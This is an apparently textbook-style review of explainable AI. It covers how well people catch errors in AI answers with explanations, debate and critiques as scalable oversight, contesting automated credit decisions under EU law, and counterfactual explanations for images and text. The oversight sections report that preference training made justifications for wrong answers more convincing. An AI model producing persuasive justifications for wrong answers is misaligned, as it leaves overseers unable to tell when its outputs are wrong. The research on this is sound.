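| Term | Answer | Rater's judgment without the justification | Share judged correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*_FP | Wrong (*G* = 0) | Accepts (*c*₀ = 0) | 0.40 |
| *v*_TN | Wrong (*G* = 0) | Rejects (*c*₀ = 1) | 0.80 |
| *v*_FN | Right (*G* = 1) | Rejects (*c*₀ = 0) | 0.70 |
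| *v*_TP | Right (*G* = 1) | Accepts (*c*₀ = 1) | 0.94 |

These figures give a *v*_bal of 0.71. Because the four groups count equally, a rater can't score well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. If the model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but has a *v*_bal of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters. They had first compared such models with 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to mathematics problems and found moderate agreement, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The justifications did not help the students, who judged 84% of answers correctly without them and 81% with them.

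Several obvious remedies failed to raise verifiability consistently. Rewriting the justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered verifiability on school arithmetic for all three models tested, and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain hardly helped, because the models' confidence often didn't match whether their answers were correct.

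Further training made answers much more accurate without making errors easier to detect. One stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to give answers that people or other models prefer. It reduced one small model's *v*_FP on school arithmetic from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the justifications for wrong answers more convincing. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability. This comparison is harder to interpret because strong models make their mistakes on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. Grouping the answers by *c*₀ only partly corrects for this.

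Two methods did raise verifiability. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares an answer with several other answers to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. This raised *v*_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics, but didn't work reliably for factual questions. In "oracle-rephrase", a stronger model checks each claim and marks the doubtful ones in the text. This raised *v*_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 for factual questions. Both methods add information missing from the original justification, which fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

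The gains are modest, and the raters were language models. Oracle-rephrase also requires a checker with more knowledge than the model that wrote the answer. A bank with such a checker might do better to use it to write the answer.

### Research after seeing the answer

Even a reviewer with time and evidence may look mainly for support for the answer she has already seen, a tendency called confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* as a problem for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

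In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, chatted with a GPT-3.5 model and answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its answer was right for three of the four questions. Half the participants read an argument for each option before the chat. The paper names GPT-4 as the source of these arguments in one place but refers to a single model elsewhere.

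People improved from about 55% correct to 71%, but would have scored 75% by always giving the model's answer. The chat roughly tripled the odds that people who read both arguments gave to the model's answer, compared with a fivefold increase for the others. In an unplanned analysis, those who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Offering a bonus for good questioning had no significant effect either.

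People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model itself gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. This takes skill, but it also depends on the model contradicting itself when questioned.

The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions in the same areas. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, along with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. The lists made no significant difference. People who received them were correct 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about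 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so the experiment was a weak test of whether good guidance helps.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later batch of participants, who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. People may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it, though confirming some claims doesn't show that the rest are true.

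The design can't rule out the simpler explanation that the evidence people found online seemed to favour the wrong answer. Testing this would require some people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer first. Ten people did work without AI, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and ten is too few to show which explanation is right.

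### Critiques and opposing arguments

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

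In those comparisons, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made trusting it a bad strategy. A bank reviewer's situation is closer to open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it chose and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges. An opposing argument helped these judges when the overseen model was wrong and hurt them when it was right, much as it did for people in the study by Si and colleagues.

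More recent work favours debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people recorded an initial opinion on a factual claim and then questioned either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds. The models cited reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker models correct theirs. If so, researchers can't rely on weak models to stand in for people when testing debate.

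A written critique is simpler than a debate because it only has to identify what might be wrong with an answer. Suppose the model writes, in its page on the loan applicant, that his income of £36,000 comfortably covers the repayments. An explanation that only supports this claim might add that he has been in the same job for four years. A critique might be that his payslips imply an income of £30,000. The loan officer then has a reason to doubt the income figure and can check it against the payslips, losing only a minute if the critique is wrong.

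The two arguments about Joe Torre similarly showed readers what to check. They disagreed about whether he ranked third or fifth, which anyone with access to the record could look up. But Si and colleagues did not test showing people both arguments along with the passages, so people had to choose by how the arguments sounded. Their results may therefore understate how useful opposing arguments are to a reviewer who can check the record.

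Critiques can also have too much influence. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, so it is weak evidence, and the ratings may have agreed because the critique was good. But reviewers who start from the same critique may all miss whatever it leaves out.

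Knowing where to look doesn't guarantee that people find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display for checking AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The display lists what the task requires and what the agent assumed. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Results from older models

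More capable models have since replaced the ones used in most of these experiments. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did the 2025 debate study. Warren and colleagues used a mid-sized model that anyone can download. Even the strongest models that Zhu and colleagues compared, such as Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer the best available.

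The accuracy figures for the models are therefore out of date, but the finding that readers tend to believe a fluent explanation probably still holds, because it is about people rather than models. In three of the studies, people noticed errors because the model contradicted itself. A better model should make fewer mistakes but also contradict itself less often, so people may lose their main clue and find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

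As models improve, showing people opposing arguments could become more or less useful. Better models can write stronger arguments for the wrong side, but they can also write critiques that identify real errors more precisely. If people still responded as they did in 2023, they would lose about 13 points of accuracy and gain 1 from seeing both sides of every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time. A bank with such a model would do better to show opposing arguments only for the loans where a mistake would be most expensive.

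## Contesting a decision with an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. Unlike the reviewers in the last two sections, she could get the output changed only by convincing someone else that it was wrong.

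The company had sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but neither explains a refusal. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had to give her meaningful information about the assessment, or at least explain properly why it couldn't. The ruling became final, but the company sent nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Viennese court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance on EU law. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

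### What the law gives a person to work with

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice read the two provisions together and held that the main purpose of the information is to let people state their view of the decision and contest it. CK could therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and it had to be plain enough for her to understand which data the company had used. In its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used the data. The company must provide this explanation even if its calculations are complicated.

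An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Viennese court could accept a statement of to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. "With an income of £36,000 you would have been approved" is a statement of this kind, though the Court didn't use the word counterfactual.

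The Court's suggestion allows such a statement but does not require one. It also leaves open which of the many possible changes the company must describe, so the company could choose whichever suits it. The Court considered only whether CK would find the statement transparent and intelligible, not whether she could use it to find a mistake. She can check her data under a separate right to see them, and anyone preparing a challenge should use both that right and the right to an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet gave the phone operator a different profile from the one it sent her, she can also ask for that profile and an explanation of the difference.

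Companies often object that their scoring method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore be able to check a formula that the person never sees. Austria had a rule that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court held that EU law doesn't permit it.

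These GDPR rights leave a gap when a person takes part in the decision. Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. Consumers can ask for an explanation, state their view and request a review whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. It is less clear whether people can rely on that article yet, because the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in 2026.

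US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but not the figure that would have led to approval. An applicant told "income insufficient for the amount of credit requested" knows to check the income in their record, but can't tell how far they were from approval.

Sometimes the lender can't explain the decision either. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that an institution using an opaque score also struggles to tell whether a particular score is wrong, and to correct it. CK's phone operator may well have been in that position, since another company had computed the score.

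### Contesting compared with recourse and justification

CK's right to information is of little use if the information can't support a complaint. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine whether counterfactuals can support one. They call a decision contestable if the decision subject has information on which she can base a demand that the institution revoke it. Revoking here includes reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again.

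They distinguish contesting a decision from two other uses of explanations, justification and recourse. Justification here concerns whether an institution should use the model at all, whereas earlier sections used the word for reasons that support a single output. Experts assess this from the model's overall record, and the institution has the burden of proof. Recourse concerns one person's next application. It assumes that the last decision was sound and that both sides want the next one to go better. Someone who contests a decision assumes that it was faulty and has to find the fault herself, using information from an institution that may not want her to find it.

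A bank can therefore have a good justification for its model and still be wrong about an applicant. If the model is right in 95% of cases, he may be in the other 5%. Good recourse, meaning advice on how to qualify next time, doesn't help him either. It implies that he has to change, which is misleading if the bank made the mistake.

Huang and Grote also distinguish information that is enough to start a review from the stronger information needed to overturn the decision. They require only the weaker kind, which shows a serious possibility of error.

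### Which errors a counterfactual reveals

Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to demand a review. Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs for which an algorithm screened applicants partly on a personality test. To contest his rejection, he needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If it wouldn't have, he hardly had a case. Even if it would have, he still had to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the work. Behm could support the last point with reports from earlier jobs, but another applicant given the same counterfactual might have none.

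A search for the smallest change may not return the counterfactual that a person needs. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The extra year may count as the smaller change, but they argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. That is surely right, since his race should have made no difference, even if another change would also have got him the job. People can rarely change the variables that an employer must ignore, so a single counterfactual will seldom serve both recourse and contesting.

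A decision can also depend on a combination of protected attributes. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if either her race or her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of two yes-or-no attributes takes three altered inputs, and checking every combination of ten takes 1,023. Huang and Grote see this growth as a serious drawback. It seems manageable for a bank, which can run a thousand inputs automatically and show the applicant only those that changed the decision. An attribute that the bank doesn't record is harder to check, because nobody can change race in an input that has no entry for it. Even if the input includes race, changing only race would miss discrimination by postcode.

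A model may also rely on a pattern that is sound in general but doesn't hold for a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so he can object that this reasoning doesn't apply to him.

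The example shows that a counterfactual can help someone who has the right knowledge to object, but that a successful objection may not prove the prediction wrong. Thalassaemia itself can cause anaemia and tiredness. Yaojun has found a good argument against the model's apparent reason, but the model's prediction may still be correct. Similarly, a refused borrower might weaken the bank's reason by showing that his low income matters less than usual because he pays no rent, but the bank may still be right that he would default.

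### A wrong figure in the record

Counterfactuals are a poor way of finding clerical errors, which should be the easiest mistakes to correct. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. She can discover the error if the bank tells her which ratio would have been low enough, because hers already is, but not if it tells her about some other variable.

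The same can happen to the loan applicant. Suppose he earns £38,000 but the bank has recorded £30,000. Using the weighted search, the bank writes to him that he would have got the loan with a debt of £4,000. He does owe £12,000, so nothing in the letter looks wrong, and he may spend years paying off debt because of a typing error. If the bank had written that he would have got the loan with an income of £36,000, he would have noticed the error at once.

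Even a letter with both counterfactuals can hide errors. Suppose he earns £34,000 and owes £9,000, but the bank has recorded £30,000 and £12,000. His true income is below £36,000 and his true debt is above £4,000, so both counterfactuals seem to confirm the refusal. But with the right figures he scores 0.04 × 34 − 0.03 × 9 − 1.08 = 0.01, and the bank would have approved him. A sentence that also gives the recorded value, such as "reduce debt from £12,000 to £4,000", would expose the debt error, but it can expose errors only in the variables it mentions.

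Huang and Grote instead recommend showing people their record and asking whether it is correct. The bank can then correct any errors and run the application again.

### Letting people test their own changes

For errors that aren't in the record, Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects choose changes themselves and run them through the model a limited number of times. Behm could have tried a better personality score and then a different race. The loan applicant could enter his true income and debt together and see that the model would approve him, which neither of the bank's counterfactuals had suggested. People know things about themselves that the institution doesn't, and when they choose the changes, the institution has less opportunity to pick counterfactuals that suit it.

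The number of questions has to be limited because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. In the loan example, the bank's two counterfactuals reveal its whole rule. Most real models are more complicated, but a bank would still have reason to limit the questions.

People who can ask only a few questions need to ask the right ones. Huang and Grote compare the decision subject to a patient with a headache, who knows everything about his own life but not which recent change might have caused the pain. A good doctor asks questions that help identify the cause. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could do the same for people who contest decisions. Model cards, short documents about a model's performance, could also list the variables that usually matter most.

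Huang and Grote didn't test the proposal on anyone. The slider experiment described earlier is a reason for caution, because people who controlled the search explored more but learned no more about the model. However, the proposal's main advantage is that people can use what they know about themselves, which participants in that experiment couldn't do because its variables were named only with letters. Case workers would also make the scheme expensive. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, and warn that people who are already privileged may be best placed to exploit what they learn about a model.

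### The argument that explanations cannot show a wrong decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that popular explanation methods can't provide sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. They judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who will, so it lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ.

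On this account, a refusal can be wrong because the applicant would in fact have repaid. It can also be wrong relative to the facts that the bank considers. Let *x* be the true facts about him and *x̃* the recorded ones, and let *p* be the true probability of repayment and *p̂* the model's estimate. Then the refusal is wrong in this narrower sense if

*p*(*x*) > τ, although *p̂*(*x̃*) ≤ τ

Nobody can observe *p*(*x*), so the applicant has to infer the error indirectly. Many researchers expect him to notice when an explanation clashes with common sense, for example by suggesting that asking for a larger loan would have improved his chances. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that common sense is right in such cases and work out what follows.

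The common-sense rule that applies to counterfactuals is that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £35,900 and tells them that £36,000 would have been enough. If the two applications deserve the same decision, the bank's model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be the approval at £36,000, in which case the refusal was right. The counterfactual therefore shows only that the model makes an error somewhere close to the applicant.

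This proof is sound, but the applicant's position is worse than it implies. Every threshold separates people who are almost identical. If all such pairs had to receive the same decision, a chain of £1 steps would connect the poorest applicant to the richest, and the bank would have to lend to everyone or to no one. The rule that similar people must receive the same decision therefore can't hold everywhere, and a decision that breaks it may only show that the bank has a threshold.

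Freiesleben and colleagues obtain similar results for two other methods. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's. If the formula fits well enough and gives income a negative weight where more income should help, the model's output for at least one nearby input must be wrong, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Anchors looks for conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same, such as "debt above £10,000" for refusals. If some fact about the applicant ought to guarantee approval, and it often occurs together with those conditions, the model must be wrong about some similar case, though not necessarily his. The bank can reply that this proves very little, since most models make some errors.

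The argument covers only explanations that conflict with a rule of thumb, though. An applicant can also compare an explanation with a fact, such as the income on his payslips. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept wrong data as grounds for reversing a decision, and a counterfactual is one way to notice such errors.

They also set discrimination aside because other researchers already discuss it widely. A counterfactual that changes only a person's race describes how the model treated that individual, and it can support a complaint whether or not he would have repaid the loan. Their standard is stricter than Huang and Grote's because they ask what would justify reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing it. An explanation that looks absurd can be a good reason for a loan officer to reopen the file even if it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

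Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such explanations alone shouldn't count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR's right to contest. This seems to conflict with the Court's suggestion in CK's case that a statement about different data could be good enough. The two positions are compatible only because the Court was interpreting the right to information and didn't decide whether such a statement gives a person everything she needs for a challenge.

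### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The simplest is proof that the bank used wrong data, plus a rerun of the model on the correct data. If the result changes, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.

Another kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve him. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about him, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares.

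The 30% figure describes the training procedure, not the chance that the bank's refusal was wrong. If refusal was the right decision, the bank's model was right, however many other models disagreed. A 70 to 30 split still favours refusal, so it is a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it. If all 100 models agree, the theorem gives a minimum of zero, even if they are all wrong.

The third kind of evidence is a fact that the model did not use. If an algorithm flags a student for cheating, she can produce her essay's drafts and version history. The loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. He would have to explain why this makes him more likely to repay, since the bank has no model that takes it into account. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports such submissions, because it gives people the right to express their point of view.

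They add a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker knows the true probabilities. As stated, the theorem holds only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and each applicant in a group has an 89% chance. The bank approves them all and can expect to make the wrong decision for 11% of them. It then learns that half the group will certainly repay and that each person in the other half has a 78% chance. It now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and can expect to make the wrong decision for 39% of the whole group.

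The bank may still be better off, because a default usually costs it more than a lost customer. The case for considering all the evidence therefore rests on the bank's interests, and doing so may not reduce wrongful refusals. When an applicant contests a refusal, he chooses what evidence to submit, so most of it will favour him. That improves his prospects, but it also gives the bank a reason to give his evidence less weight.

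These demands would cost lenders money. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models, opening a model to questions and answering every submission could be burdensome and expose business secrets. They reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that a lender who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### The steps of a challenge

The loan applicant should check his record first, because this takes no expertise and an error there can be enough to reverse the refusal. He asks the bank for the data it used and the score it received or computed. If a figure is wrong, he sends proof and asks the bank to rerun the same model with the correct figure.

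If the record is correct, the applicant needs an explanation of the decision. He should ask how changing each protected attribute, or a likely proxy such as his postcode, would affect the decision, and which changes would get him the loan next time. If the bank lets him test changes himself, the protected attributes and proxies are good ones to try first. If nothing improper turns up, he can still submit facts that the model lacked and ask for a person to review the case. If the bank withholds information as a trade secret, an EU applicant can take the matter to the data protection authority or a court.

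| What went wrong | What would show it | What a counterfactual adds |
|---|---|---|
| The bank recorded a wrong figure | The record, proof of the true figure and a rerun | A clue, if it mentions that variable |
| The model used a protected attribute | A changed decision when only that attribute changes | The evidence itself, if the bank discloses it |
| A general pattern doesn't fit this person | Facts about the person that break the pattern | A hint about which pattern to dispute |
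| Equally good models disagree | The decisions of retrained models | Nothing |
| The model lacked an important fact | Documents that establish the fact | Little |

### Explanations and the intention to appeal

An explanation can make people less likely to challenge a decision. UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read neither. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

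The researchers present this as good news for courts, and it may be. Appeals take time and money, and someone who understands why she lost may rightly conclude that she would lose again. But the explanations may also have persuaded people not to appeal when they should have.

The total number of appeals doesn't show which of these readings is correct. Suppose 100 people receive decisions against them, 20 of which are wrong, and half of the people in each group appeal. There are then 10 appeals against wrong decisions and 40 against right ones. Suppose also that explanations reduce the total from 50 to 40. If they discourage only hopeless appeals, there are still 10 appeals against wrong decisions and 30 against right ones. If they discourage everyone equally, there are 8 and 32, and two people who would have appealed now accept a wrong decision. To tell which is happening, researchers would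 have to give some participants a decision containing an error they could discover, as the experiments with reviewers did.

Two details suggest that the explanations discouraged appeals without helping people judge whether the decision was wrong. The general explanation of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation, although a general account can't show anyone whether her own case went wrong. And the strongest link between explanations and trust was a feeling of being respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship, but people can feel respected by a court even when it has made a mistake. However, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale, so many participants were still inclined to appeal after reading an explanation. Participants were also only imagining a loss, and people who had really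 lost something might read the explanation more critically.

Earlier experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, fit the finding about trust. People considered proceedings less fair before an AI judge than before a human one, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or when the parties had a hearing. A hearing is more promising for contesting a decision, because it lets people point out a mistake as well as giving them a reason to feel fairly treated.

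Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in UK justice, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluations had mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks. A court that introduced explanations and then saw fewer appeals could record this as a gain in efficiency without learning whether the appeals people didn't bring would have succeeded.

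## Moving an explanation method to another kind of data

A bank's method for explaining loan decisions would need changes before a hospital could use it. The search formula would carry over, because it applies to any input *x* for which some nearby *x*′ gives the output *y*′. But before a computer can run the search, someone has to specify five things for the new data: units of change that a person can name, a measure of distance between cases, a model of what is plausible, rules about what the search may alter, and an output with a definite alternative.

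In lending, the bank can get most of what a counterfactual explanation needs with little effort. The columns in its table already have names, data on its other customers shows how much each column varies, and the only alternative to a refusal is an approval. Suppose instead that a hospital's model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, or a college's model fails a student's essay.

### What breaks in an X-ray and an essay

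An X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains just over a million numbers. "Pixel 412 in row 305 would have been lighter" has the same form as "your income would have been £36,000", but a radiologist couldn't use it, because she thinks about things like a shadow at the base of the left lung. That shadow consists of thousands of pixels, and the data doesn't mark its outline. The words in the essay, unlike pixels, mean something to a reader, but their effect depends on the sentence around them. Deleting "not" from "this does not follow" reverses the student's claim, and replacing "not" with "table" makes the sentence nonsense.

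The bank's distance fails on the X-ray immediately. Some pixels in the corners are black in nearly every X-ray, so their median absolute deviation is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Dropping the division causes a different failure. Take a simplified model that multiplies each of a million pixel values, between 0 and 1, by a weight close to 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds up the results. Suppose its score has to move by 0.39 to change "pneumonia" to "normal". Shifting every pixel by one of 255 grey levels, or about 0.0039, is enough if each shift is in the right direction:

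1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0039 = 0.39

The two X-rays would look identical. Squared distance favours tiny changes across many pixels, while absolute distance would turn at least a few thousand scattered pixels black or white, which would look like dust. Researchers call a change adversarial if it alters a model's output without altering anything that matters to a person. The loan model is safe from such changes because it has only two variables, so it can't be swayed by a million tiny changes added together.

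The essay has no median word to measure from. The college could count changed words, but then deleting "not" would count as a smaller change than correcting two spelling mistakes, and rewriting a paragraph without altering its argument would count as a very large one.

The bank could keep its counterfactuals plausible by using only the records of real customers. The hospital could show the radiologist the most similar X-ray that its model classifies as normal, but it would come from another patient, with different ribs and a different heart, and she couldn't tell which differences mattered. Another student's successful essay would also be plausible, but it wouldn't show a student which differences mattered either.

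Moving the method to another kind of data can change the purpose of the rules about what may vary, as well as their contents. The bank holds age fixed because the applicant needs an explanation to act on and can't change their age. The radiologist instead wants to know what the model relied on, including things it should have ignored, such as a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A rule that kept the marker fixed would hide the model's reliance on it. The student can revise his argument but not the exam question, so a rule like the bank's suits him.

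Finally, a counterfactual search has to aim for a different output from the one the model gave. The obvious alternative to a fail is a pass, but the alternative to "pneumonia" might be "normal" or "heart failure", and someone has to choose. If the college's model writes a page of comments instead of a grade, the search has no alternative to aim for.

### Images

Changing an image's pixels directly can make it look unrealistic, so researchers search among pictures that a generative model can produce. An encoder compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers *z*, and a decoder 𝒟 turns such a list back into an image. The search alters *z* instead of the pixels, so the result looks much more like a real picture.

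This made the methods expensive to move, because each one needed a generator trained on the right kind of picture. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, try to avoid that by using generators that other people have already trained: Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs of faces, and PathLDM for microscope images of tissue. Their method minimises

β·ℓ(*f̂*(𝒟(*z*)), *y*′) + λ₁‖*z* − *z*₀‖₁ + λ₂‖*z* − *z*₀‖₂

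where *z*₀ is the compressed original. As in the loan search, the first term penalises missing the target and the others penalise change. The function *f̂* is a smoothed copy of the classifier, trained to imitate it while reacting less to tiny changes. The method also restores the original image wherever the edit has changed little, which keeps the changes to a few places. For a second counterfactual, it blocks the regions that the first one altered.

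Zeid and Bender compared it with four methods that use a generator trained on the dataset in question. They measured what share of the counterfactuals that changed the classifier's output also changed a smoothed classifier's output. A low share suggests that many of the counterfactuals were adversarial.

| Method | Blond hair | Smile | Tumour in tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 73% | 98% | 33% |
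| DIME | 64% | 90% | 48% |
| FastDIME | 63% | 78% | 36% |
| SCE | 100% | 92% | 95% |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | 87% | 100% | 76% |

The borrowed generators did well, but SCE, which used its own generator, still did better on hair and tissue. The measure favours both methods because the smoothed classifier used for scoring was trained in much the same way as the one that guided their searches.

The method is also less portable than the word "pretrained" suggests, because the smoothed copy has to be trained again for every classifier. When Zeid and Bender replaced that copy with the original classifier on the hair task, the share fell from 87% to 44%, so much of the benefit came from the copy. The generator also has to suit the data. PathLDM had already been developed for tissue images, and a hospital would need an equivalent for chest X-rays, which this study didn't include.

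The tissue experiment shows how such a method could help a hospital. Zeid and Bender selected the data so that tumours came from one hospital and healthy tissue from another, so the classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour. Retraining it with the counterfactuals removed 48% of its errors, compared with 22% for the next best method. At that rate, a classifier that was right 80% of the time would become right about 90% of the time. This helps the developer who retrains the model, but Zeid and Bender didn't test whether a pathologist looking at an edited image would notice that the classifier was relying on the hospital.

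Image resolution also affects what an explanation method can find. On faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the method showed that a classifier for blond hair also depended on blue eyes. FastDIME missed this because it had to shrink the photographs. Small details often matter in X-rays, so a hospital should be wary of a method that works only on shrunken images.

### Text

With text, the reader can at least see what has changed. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) tested five methods on two classifiers built from BERT, a small language model. One classified sentences from film reviews as favourable or not, and the other predicted whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. They used 1,000 examples for each classifier.

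Two of the methods substitute words. HotFlip, which comes from research on attacking classifiers, looks for the replacements that most affect the classifier's output, whether or not they make sense. It finds them using the classifier's gradients, which indicate how the output responds to small changes. CLOSS searches in a similar way, but only among words that are likely in that position according to a language model.

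The other three rewrite the sentence. Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. FIZLE is a set of prompts for a general language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, and has two versions. The direct version asks for a counterfactual, and the guided version first has the model pick out the important words.

| Method | Reviews: output changed | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: output changed | Questions: perplexity |
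|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to GPT-2, so lower figures mean more natural prose. On both tasks, CLOSS changed the output most often and the language models wrote more natural sentences. But the direct FIZLE prompt's rate of changing the output fell from 88% on one task to 42% on the other, even though both tasks used the same language and the same kind of classifier.

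McAleese and Keane suggest that on the question task, it isn't always possible to tell which words matter to the classifier without its gradients. This fits the contrast with reviews, where words that sound favourable to a person usually also count as favourable for a classifier, so a model trained on English can guess them. It can't guess in the same way which cues BERT uses to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Picking out the important words first made the guided version worse on that task. Kalyvas and colleagues found something similar when models edited texts to change their own predictions.

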